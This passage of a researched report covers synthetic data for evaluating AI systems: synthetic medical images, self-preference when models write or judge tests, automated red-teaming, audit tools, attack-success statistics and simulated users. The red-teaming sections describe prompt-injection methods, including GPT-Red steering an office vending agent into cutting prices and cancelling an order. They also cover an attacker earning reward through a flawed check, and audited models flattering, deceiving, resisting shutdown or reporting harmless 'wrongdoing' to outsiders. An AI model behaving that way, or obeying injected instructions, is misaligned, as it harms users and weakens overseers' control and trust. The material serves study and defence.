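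They also used the method to predict how models would perform in another country. They trained seven models and a generator on US cancer records, took the distribution of a few characteristics, such as age, from UK patients, and had the generator fill in the rest. The estimated accuracies were off by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 25.8 points for the unadjusted US test set. The seven models also ranked in the same order on the synthetic records as on the real UK data. The method works only if the remaining characteristics and outcomes relate to the known ones in the same way in both countries. That seems to have held here, but a hospital can't check it without UK outcomes.

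The researchers warn that the method may fail when a group has only a few records, which is when a hospital would most want to use it. As a safeguard, they can train several generators and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. But the generators all learn from the same records, so they could all produce the same wrong answer. The method by Bashari and colleagues offers stronger protection by limiting the damage from poor synthetic data.

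### Medical images

Some synthetic medical images come from simulations of anatomy and physics. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a set of 45,000 simulated mammograms called M-SYNTH. According to the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, the images vary in breast size, breast density and X-ray exposure, and some contain lesions. Because the program places each lesion, its location is known, and the reference answers are as reliable as those of a question template. The catalogue recommends the set for comparing AI tools, which is a more modest use than estimating how many cancers a tool would find in real patients.

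Simulation also lets researchers change one thing at a time. For example, they can image the same simulated breast at two radiation doses, which would be hard to justify with a patient. Tushar, Dahal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Utility of the virtual imaging trials methodology for objective characterization* that such trials help explain what drives an AI system's performance, including the physics of the scanner.

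Other images come from generative models trained on real scans, and these raise harder questions because nobody specified the anatomy. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (Radiological Society of North America, 2026) describes a study in which neither radiologists nor AI models could easily tell generated X-rays from real ones. The radiologists' years of experience made no difference to their accuracy. One of the researchers said that the fakes "often look too perfect". That would be a problem in a test set because real scans include awkward and untidy cases.

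Synthetic images can each be convincing and still lack variety as a set. *Beyond Fidelity* (2026) compared synthetic images with patients' images by measuring features of each one and plotting the results. For CT scans of the brain's blood vessels, two synthetic sets each formed a tight cluster, while the real scans spread over a much larger area. An AI tool could score well on every image in such a cluster and fail on the many patients outside it. William & Mary's *making medical images make sense* (2025) describes a statistical test by GuanNan Wang and colleagues that also found systematic gaps between real and synthetic medical images.

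There is more evidence on training with synthetic images than on testing with them. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies and found that models trained only on synthetic images generally did worse than models trained on real ones. For tools that outline organs or tumours, a standard measure of accuracy was typically about 10% lower. This suggests that the synthetic images lacked something the models needed to learn, and a test set made in the same way would probably lack it too. The reviewers judged only 60 studies to have a low risk of bias, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

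A better check is whether synthetic images lead to the same conclusion as real ones. Yulia Gel, Jaidev Goel and colleagues published a method for checking this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to Virginia Tech's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026). The method combines statistics with computational topology, which describes an image by features of its shape, such as connected patches and holes. The team compared synthetic mammograms with real patients' data across different radiation doses to assess whether the synthetic images could stand in for patients in a trial.

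Gel and her colleagues are now discussing with the FDA how to adapt the method for reviewing devices before and after they reach the market. The announcement includes no figures for how closely the synthetic and real results agreed. The method also requires real images for comparison, so it can reduce the number of patients in a trial but can't replace all of them.

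## Does a model have an advantage on a test it wrote?

GPT-4o came first on both the synthetic and the expert-written Wix questions. But it had written the synthetic ones and judged all the answers, so the scores can't show how much of its lead came from better answers.

Self-bias, the advantage a model has on a test that it wrote or judges itself, has several possible sources:

- The generator may choose subject matter that it knows well.
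- It may word questions in a style that it finds easy to interpret.
- It may write a wrong reference answer and then give the same wrong answer when it takes the test.
- If it also acts as judge, it may prefer answers that read like its own.

Replacing the judge with exact matching removes only the last of these.

### Measuring the advantage

A high score on its own test doesn't prove that a model is favoured, because the test may be easy for everyone. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test, and then compare two tests:

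self-bias = (relative score on the model's own test) − (relative score on a human-written test)

Suppose the reference models average 60% on both tests. A model that scores 60% on the human-written test and 66% on the test it wrote has relative scores of 1.00 and 1.10, so its self-bias is 0.10.

The researchers had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write their own versions of established human-written tests. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. However, the human-written tests are an imperfect baseline. A statistical check found signs of contamination for two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Contamination raises a model's score on the human-written test, which makes its self-bias look smaller and that of the other models look larger.

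To separate the sources, Yuan and colleagues let each model supply one part of the test at a time.

| What the model supplied | Bias in mathematics | Bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Style: it reworded human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Subject matter: it wrote questions, which another model reworded and answered | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Reference answers: it answered human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

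They attribute about 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong reference answers. These percentages are rough because they are shares of the sum of the three effects, which in both subjects is larger than the self-bias it is meant to explain (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics).

The subject-matter figure also depends on OpenAI's o3-mini, which reworded and answered the generated questions. People should have done this, but that was impractical across so many settings. The figure for reference answers may be too high because it comes from human-written questions, and a model might make fewer mistakes on questions it chose to write. Even so, wrong answers have by far the largest figure in both subjects and are probably the main cause.

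### How wrong reference answers favour the generator

Suppose a model writes a 1,000-item test in which 80 reference answers are wrong. When it takes the test, it gives the true answer to 900 items and repeats its 80 errors. An unrelated model also gives the true answer to 900 items, but its errors are independent of the faulty reference answers and never match them.

| | Generator | Unrelated model |
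|---|---|---|
| Points on the 920 items with correct reference answers | 900 | 828 |
| Points on the 80 items with wrong reference answers | 80 | 0 |
| Score | 98.0% | 82.8% |

The two models are equally accurate, yet their scores differ by 15.2 percentage points. The unrelated model gives the true answer to 72 of the 80 faulty items and loses the point each time. If reviewers correct 60 of the 80, the scores become 92.0% and 88.2%.

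The gap will usually be smaller in practice, because a generator doesn't repeat every mistake and other models share some of its errors. But some advantage is to be expected. Yuan and colleagues prove that models, on average, match their own reference answers at least as often as they match those of a model picked at random from the group. For a group of *T* models, where *p*ᵢ(*y*) is the probability that model *i* gives answer *y*, the difference between the two match rates is

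(1/2*T*²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (*p*ᵢ(*y*) − *p*ⱼ(*y*))²

A sum of squares can't be negative, and this one is zero only if all the models answer with the same probabilities. Suppose that on a question with two options, one model picks A 90% of the time and another picks B 90% of the time. Whichever option is correct, each model matches its own reference answer 82% of the time, but matches a reference answer from a randomly chosen one of the two models only 50% of the time.

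The result holds on average across the group, but individual models can be exceptions. A low-confidence model may match a high-confidence model's answers more often than its own.

### Mixing generators

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose uses several generators:

1. Each generator sees the topics and other attributes that all of them suggested, and merges these into one list before it writes.
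2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
3. The original generator reads the other models' answers and reasoning, then reconsiders its reference answer.
4. The system pools the tests. It gives more weight to a generator whose test produces scores that correlate well with those on the pooled test, and recalculates the weights until they settle.

None of this needs human labels, and it uses about 30% more tokens (the chunks of text that models process). Across three kinds of task and two ways of generating items, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

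Most of the improvement came from pooling. In mathematics, with the better generation method, the first three steps together reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling then cut it to 0.022, and weighting to 0.014. Some of the reduction is dilution, since a model that wrote a seventh of the items has an advantage on only that seventh.

Pooling doesn't correct the reference answers. In o3-mini's grading, the share of correct answers rose only from 87.7% to 89.2% after the third step. A pooled test can therefore be fair to the models and still have a wrong reference answer on about one item in ten, so its scores may be good for comparing models but poor estimates of their accuracy.

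Some test builders limit what the generator can decide. *SOMA* (2026), a test of how well models understand body movements in first-person video, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate questions and also tests it. Gemini only fills in fixed templates, and rules determine the right and wrong options from annotations of the video. The builders also drop any question that Gemini and at least one other model can answer without the video, which might even put Gemini at a slight disadvantage.

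Self-bias doesn't always show up. In *MentalBench* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis based on the standard American manual, GPT-5.1 scored 35.5% on the items it had generated and 36.7% and 36.0% on items from two other models. In *SemVerBench* (2026), a test of the rules for which software versions satisfy a requirement, GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on items from its own vendor's model than on items from other vendors' models. But only 60 items came from its own vendor, so chance could explain the gap, and no model in the study had a significant advantage. Zheng and colleagues found that own-model and same-family effects varied from one generated test to another, so a developer can't measure self-bias once and subtract the same amount from scores on every test.

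### When the generator also judges

The clearest case of a model ranking its own translations first comes from *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written a text judged its translations. The table gives the average rank of each model's translations, where 1 is best.

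| Model ranked | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own test minus its average rank on its rivals' tests, so a negative number means the model ranks better on its own test. Self-bias is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78)/2 = −0.55 for Claude, −0.26 for Gemini and −0.29 for GPT-4.1.

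To isolate the effect of writing the texts, the researchers replaced the judge with a separate automatic measure of translation quality. Self-bias shrank to −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. They conclude that the effects of writing and judging compound each other. Claude's results fit that conclusion well, but the two effects don't simply add up. When GPT-4.1 judged translations of human-written texts, its self-bias was −0.44, larger than when it both wrote the texts and judged the translations.

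The writing effect probably arises because models have a narrow range in languages they know poorly. Each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even on different topics. Over a fifth of Gemini's texts kept repeating the same phrases, and Gemini translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. Using the most varied quarter of each model's texts instead of the least varied quarter reduced the writing effect from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini and from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT-4.1, and eliminated it for Claude.

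These results come from a setting that favours self-bias. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias never exceeded 0.15 in either direction. On open-ended chat prompts in English, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than its rivals ranked it. In translation between widely used languages, all three models did so well that the researchers could hardly measure a difference.

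The definition has a weakness too, because it treats the rivals' rankings as the truth. If two models favour themselves, they will push the third one down, and it will seem to overrate itself even if it judges fairly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of self-preference is therefore relative. Self-bias also mattered less when models differed widely in quality. All three models ranked three weaker, openly available models in the same order.

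### Search engines

*Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024) compared many more systems, all of them search engines. Developers test search engines with a set of queries and a list of the documents relevant to each. The researchers had GPT-4 and a smaller, older model called T5 write queries from passages of text, and professional assessors kept 31 of the 97 queries. The researchers then compared how 31 search systems ranked on these synthetic queries and on 51 real ones.

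When GPT-4 also decided which passages were relevant, the ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.86 with the fully human ranking. The result depended heavily on those decisions, as tau fell to 0.16 when only the passage each query was generated from counted as relevant. From plots of the scores, the researchers concluded that there was little to no bias towards systems built on the same model as the generator.

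A second, less reassuring analysis of the same collection, *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025), found that synthetic collections overrated systems built on language models, especially when GPT-4 judged relevance. GPT-4 judged all kinds of system more leniently than people did, and GPT-based systems gained slightly more from this than traditional ones. The extra gain was 0.032 on one common measure of search quality, which runs from 0 to 1. On another measure, it was 0.018, which could be due to chance.

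That analysis is stronger evidence of bias from GPT-4's relevance judgments than from its queries. It estimates how much GPT-based systems gain from the judgments, but the claim that they also gain from the queries rests on plots of only 18 queries. The researchers add that the bias may matter less for ranking systems against each other than for estimating how well each one performs.

### Do judges prefer their own answers?

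A judge that rates its own answers highly may be right, because they may be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, allow for this by comparing each judge's scores with human ratings of the same answers:

judge's score = *a* + *b* × (human rating) + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a model from the same family wrote it)

Here *a* reflects how lenient the judge is, and *b* reflects how closely its scores follow the human ratings. γ is the bonus the judge gives its own answers, and λ is the bonus it gives answers from related models, both compared with other answers of equal quality.

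In a test of nine judges on over 5,000 answers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 when most average scores were between 0.90 and 1. But the average scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about the same amount, so a bonus this size could decide which came first.

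Newer judges vary more in whether they favour their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of answers of about equal quality, each pair in both orders. They measured bias as how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%.

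Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided which answers were equal in quality, so their preferences may affect these figures. People agreed with them on 80% of pairs in a check of deliberately hard cases. The bias fell by 31.5% on average when strongly biased judges picked separate winners for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those picks determined the overall winner.

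In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film. A model chose its own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than its general preferences predicted, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. But all five models preferred model-written text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The paper discloses that Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

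Some self-preference is also justified. Żatuchin cites work by Wei-Lin Chen, Zhepei Wei and colleagues, who found that when strong judge models prefer their own answers to questions with a checkable solution, they do so mostly because those answers are right.

### Separating the roles by vendor

If the help-desk company's assistant runs on one vendor's model, the company can use a second vendor's model to write the test and a third's to grade the answers. A different model from the same vendor is a weaker precaution, because Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that models can favor output from their own family.

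In *CoEval*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) built a system in which models take turns as generator, target and judge, but no judge scores its own vendor's models. To see whether this rule was needed, they compared GPT-4o mini with judges from other vendors. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o mini favoured its own vendor's model over a rival by 0.04 more than the other judges did in clinical reasoning, but by 0.04 less in legal analysis and in questions about drug interactions. Removing same-vendor judges changed no score by more than 0.016 and left every ranking the same.

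This mildly supports the rule, since it had little downside and made little difference. The test used 40 items per subject and only three target models, one of them clearly weaker in most comparisons. It also did not measure the generator's advantage, because the rule keeps judges separate from targets but lets a model answer questions it wrote.

Separation has limits even when it covers all three roles. Models from different vendors share some errors, and one may have been trained on another's output. When Apartsin and Aperstein added five faulty judges with the same systematic error to a panel of four good ones, the faulty judges outweighed the good ones and reversed the ranking. Changing vendors also doesn't remove the preference for model-written text that Żatuchin describes. If the company compares its assistant with its human support staff, a judge from any vendor may favour the assistant.

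A company that wants to compare models from all the leading vendors may have no neutral model left to write the test. It can have each candidate write an equal share of the items and report scores separately for each model's items. Suppose model A scores 90% on its own items and 80% on model B's, while B scores 84% on A's items and 82% on its own. A leads by 6 points on its own items and trails by 2 on B's. If both models have the same advantage on their own items, A's real lead is the average of +6 and −2, or 2 points, and the advantage is 4 points. If A benefits more than B from writing its own items, the real lead is smaller, and human-written questions would be a better way to measure it.

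## How is synthetic data used in red-teaming, and what do the results show?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The practice began in the 1960s with US military simulations used to anticipate Soviet threats, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024). An attack on a language model is usually a message or conversation meant to make it do something its developer has prohibited, such as revealing a customer's address.

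People wrote most of the early attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 of them. They tested four types of model, and only the type trained on human feedback was harder to attack at larger sizes. But people write attacks slowly, and developers want to test every new version of a model.

### The automated loop

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, handed the writing to another model. Their attacker drew tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Most later systems follow the same loop:

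1. An attacker model writes a prompt.
2. The target model answers it.
3. A judge scores how clearly the answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
4. The developers use the score to revise the attacker, or the attacker uses it to revise its next prompt.

The simplest revision is to generate many prompts and keep those that work. A stronger one is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacker so that it earns a higher average of

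judge's score − λ × (distance from the original model)

The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises the attacker for prompts that drift too far from what the original model would write, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Perez and colleagues presented automated red-teaming as one of many techniques needed to find and fix harms.

### Success and variety

Suppose an attacker model finds one approach that works on the help-desk assistant 90% of the time. If it is rewarded only for success, trying anything else will probably reduce its reward, so it will write the same attack 10,000 times in different words. The company then measures a 90% success rate but learns about only one weakness.

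*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between the variety and strength of attacks. An attacker model produces varied but weak attacks when it is simply prompted for them, and strong but similar ones when it is trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers often measure variety by counting shared word sequences or comparing embeddings, but a reworded attack can score as new on either measure.

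Wang and colleagues instead sort attacks by the kind of harm they produce (14 categories) and the style of the attack (11), which gives a grid of 154 cells. Each cell keeps the highest-scoring attack of its kind. A weak attack can therefore survive in an empty cell, while a strong one in a crowded cell has to beat the current holder. Four attackers share out the styles, and each receives a target cell and the reward

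(probability of the right harm) × (probability of the right style) × (judge's score)

so a successful attack of the wrong kind earns little.

Coverage is the share of the grid's cells that contain an attack, and the QD-Score is the sum of the scores in all the cells. On three fairly small open models, the new method's coverage was 96–98%, compared with 58–68% for an attacker trained only on success. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new method's QD-Score was 102 and the other attacker's was 64. The average score per filled cell was about 0.7 for both, so the new method scored higher on that model because it found more kinds of attack rather than stronger ones.

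Coverage can overstate a method's success, because a cell counts as filled even if the judge considered the target's answer mostly harmless. When the researchers had a different model relabel the styles, their method still came first. But they kept the original harm scores, which came from the same judge that had supplied the training reward, so this check could not show whether the attackers had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes.

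### GPT-Red

The largest published effort is OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026. It specialises in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an assistant reads, such as an email or a web page. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defenders learn against each other:

1. The system picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send out simulated private data.
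2. GPT-Red may change only a limited part of the material, typically one tool result or a few unprotected files. It can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final version.
3. Automatic checks give no reward to attacks that break these limits.
4. The defender carries out the task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task.
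5. Training updates both models.

Each time the defenders learn to resist an attack, GPT-Red has to find another. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses taught it to probe each one.

The researchers compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 public competition that were not used in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Training accounts for only part of the margin, since an ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could try drafts on the target.

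The competition also fixed the scenarios in advance. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't cover, but this comparison gave them no opportunity to do so.

In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is a single case, and the simulation closely matched the real system, but the test shows that an attack developed in a synthetic setting can work outside it.

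OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time. The table shows how often several sets of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, placed in the chat itself | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's attacks on the competition scenarios | Below 4% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a type of task held out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
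| People's attacks from the competition | 0% |

GPT-5.6's failure rate ranges from zero to nearly half, depending on the attacks. Some of the recorded failures are scoring errors, which Wallace and colleagues say affect all their tests to some extent. The zero rate is less reassuring than it looks, because people wrote those attacks before the model existed and couldn't adapt them to it.

GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less often against each new OpenAI model, partly because those models had trained on attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors. OpenAI says it will continue to use human and third-party red-teaming as well.

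### Goals the attacker has not seen

Most automated attackers learn from judges that recognise offensive or criminal content, so they are less useful to a developer who worries that a coding assistant will leak data. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to generate attacks for any goal that a developer describes in words. A larger model turns the description into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a rubric for scoring the result.

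The success rate rose from 34% to 85% on goals used in training and from 21% to 29% on new goals. These gains are hard to compare because a judge model with a generated rubric scored the first set, while rule-based detectors scored the second. The detectors can miss a success that takes an unexpected form or count an unusual refusal as a success.

For some of the new goals, the success rate was zero both before and after training. The larger model had changed the goals while writing the instructions, so the attacker pursued something different from what the detector checked for. Suppose the help-desk company wants to know whether its assistant will reveal a customer's postal address, but the larger model changes this to "personal details" in the attacker's instructions. The attacker might obtain a phone number every time, but a detector that searches for addresses would count every attack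 as a failure. The company could catch this by comparing a few of the generated attacks with the original goal.

On average, the attacking model's successful attacks were slightly less diverse after training. Adding a reward for diversity made attacks both more successful and more diverse in some runs, but other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

### Automated audits

A model may also flatter users, deceive them or try to avoid being shut down when nobody is attacking it. In 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for testing for such behaviour. A researcher writes a short description of what to investigate, called a seed instruction, and an auditor model builds the test around it.

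For the help-desk assistant, the seed might be "See whether the assistant hides its mistake after refunding the wrong customer." The auditor invents a company, writes the assistant's instructions, plays the customer and offers the assistant a refund tool. The tool isn't connected to a refund system, so when the assistant calls it, the auditor makes up the result, perhaps a message that the money went to the wrong account. A judge then scores the whole conversation.

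Anthropic's first trial ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version, which has over 170 seeds, allows up to 30 turns by default and can filter out unrealistic messages. The judge scores up to 38 aspects of behaviour from 1 to 10 and cites the messages behind each score.

If the target resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A bad score therefore shows that the auditor found a way to elicit the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is common. Anthropic calls its summary scores provisional and recommends reading the transcripts.

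Several models tried to report wrongdoing at fictional companies to outsiders, sometimes even when the "wrongdoing" was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar story pattern more than trying to prevent harm.

Bloom, a related tool, is for measuring how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, divide the work into four stages:

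1. **Understanding.** A model reads a description of the behaviour and any example conversations, and works out what to look for.
2. **Ideation.** It writes a set of scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and the target's instructions.
3. **Rollout.** It plays the user and the tools in each scenario until the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows the behaviour.

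The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7.

To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 conversations by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of the 11 judges compared. The agreement is good, but the sample is small, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying Opus 4.1's mistakes. Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether a judge is consistently too harsh, but the researchers looked at the few large disagreements and found no consistent pattern.

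Bloom was also tested on ten models given secret instructions to behave oddly, for instance to become ever more enthusiastic during a conversation. It distinguished nine of them from the same models without the instructions. The tenth was told to promote itself, but it did so about as much without the instruction. This test shows that Bloom can detect strong, deliberate quirks, which are probably easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

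The result also depends on which model runs the scenarios. When GPT-5 ran them, the enthusiastic model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one, compared with about six points higher when the other models tried ran them. An elicitation rate is meaningful only alongside the settings that produced it, and Gupta and colleagues ask users to report both.

### What an attack success rate measures

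The usual attack success rate counts goals, not attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* explains that a goal may count as achieved if any one of several hundred attempts works. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
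| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The last column comes from a published comparison of two attack methods. The first had a success rate of 89% with 392 responses per goal, and the second had a success rate of 31% with one response per goal. In the same paper, researchers tested repetition alone by sending plain requests, with no attack method, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 specialised methods had reached 88% in an earlier study, although that study used a different judge.

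The number of attempts can change which model looks safer. Suppose model A always fails on 20% of prompts and never on the rest, while model B has a 20% chance of failing each time it is given any prompt. With one attempt per prompt, both fail on about 20% of prompts. With 50 attempts, A still fails on 20% of prompts, but B fails at least once on almost all of them.

Judges add errors of their own. If a judge catches a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failed attacks, a true success rate α gives an expected measured rate of

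TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Two equally vulnerable systems can get different measured attack success rates if the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on their answers, even when its overall accuracy is the same for both. For example, if attacks succeed half the time on each system, a judge could classify 80% of the answers from each correctly and still make the second look less safe. On the first system, it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones, so the measured rate is 60%.

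The attack goals may also be faulty. One set of 160 requests labelled harmful included a question about using adult dating apps successfully. The researchers found that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. Helpful answers to such requests count as successful attacks, which raises the model's attack success rate.

The rate of harm in use depends on how many people attack the product, how skilled and persistent they are, and what other safeguards it has. Even a well-measured attack success rate of 4% doesn't mean that 4% of customers will come to harm, because most customers never attack anything. OpenAI's test on the competition scenarios left out such safeguards, so it probably overstated how often real attackers would succeed with the same methods.

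### No failures in 3,000 prompts

Suppose the help-desk company sends 3,000 attack prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3,000. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/3,000 ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent trials without a failure. A limit of 0.1% still allows up to 1,000 failures in a million prompts of the same kind.

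The limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, so a test with only English prompts gives no limit for attacks in Polish. The prompts must also be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are rewordings of ten ideas, and the assistant responds to all versions of an idea alike, the company has in effect run only ten trials, and the upper limit is 26%. Even with 3,000 independent prompts, the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125% if the judge catches only 80% of failures.

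### Confirming a failure

When real failures are rare, most of the failures a judge reports may be false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful. A judge that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 3% of the other 990 will report about 39 failures, of which about 30 are mistakes. Someone therefore has to read the flagged answers. When Wallace and colleagues inspected the only competition attack recorded as a success against GPT-5.6, they found that the grader had made a mistake.

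Attackers can also learn to cause such mistakes. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the target had instructions not to use emoji or pictograms. An attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the reply as a violation. The attacker earned its reward by exploiting a flaw in the check rather than in the target.

An answer that looks dangerous may also be made up. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites evidence that commonly used judges count some hallucinated answers as successful attacks, and warns that attacks designed to confuse the target may produce more of these answers. If a model responds to a request for a dangerous chemical procedure with invented steps that could never work, it has still failed to refuse, and its developer should know that. But the answer isn't evidence that the model can provide the real procedure. Determining whether it can requires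 checking its answers with a qualified person or against a reliable source.

If a failure appears in a simulation, the company should also repeat the test on a copy of the real product. If the help-desk assistant hid a mistaken refund in Petri, testers could connect the assistant to the actual refund software with dummy accounts, cause the same error and see what it tells the customer. They should run the test several times, because an assistant that hides the mistake once in 20 runs needs fixing too.

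## Do simulated users behave like people?

An agent, an AI system that can use tools as well as answer, often needs more than one message from the user to finish a task. If a customer writes "I want to change my order", the agent has to find out who they are, which order they mean and what they want instead. A fixed list of questions can't test this, because each message from the customer depends on the agent's last reply. Hiring people to hold every conversation is slow, so developers usually have a language model play the customer. The agent's score then depends partly on this simulated user, because a clear and patient customer is easier to help than a vague and irritable one.

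### How τ-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a widely used test of this kind, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. One of the shop tasks works like this:

1. An instruction tells the simulated user that it is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts.
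2. GPT-4 plays Mei. It sees the instruction and the conversation so far, but not the agent's use of its tools.
3. The agent sees the shop's rules and has tools for looking up and changing records. It doesn't see Mei's instruction.
4. When Mei ends the conversation, a program compares the shop's database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the facts she asked for. The database must show the bottle's return and no other change, and the messages must contain 54.04 and 41.64.

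The agent passes only if both checks succeed, however the conversation went. Each instruction must therefore have exactly one right outcome, so the researchers ran each shop task more than 40 times and rewrote ambiguous instructions. The checks still miss some faults, such as when an agent breaks the shop's rules by returning the bottle without asking Mei to confirm.

A simulated user can also have the same conversation repeatedly without remembering the last one, which lets developers measure consistency. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimated chance that *k* runs would all succeed is

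C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With six successes in eight runs, the chance of two successes in a row is 15/28, or 54%. GPT-4o, the best agent in 2024, passed 61% of shop tasks on average, but its chance of passing the same task eight times was below 25%.

According to *MUA-RL* (2025), a successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which both the agent and the simulated user have tools. The simulated user is like a customer who changes settings on a phone while the agent gives directions.

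### 451 people in the customer's role

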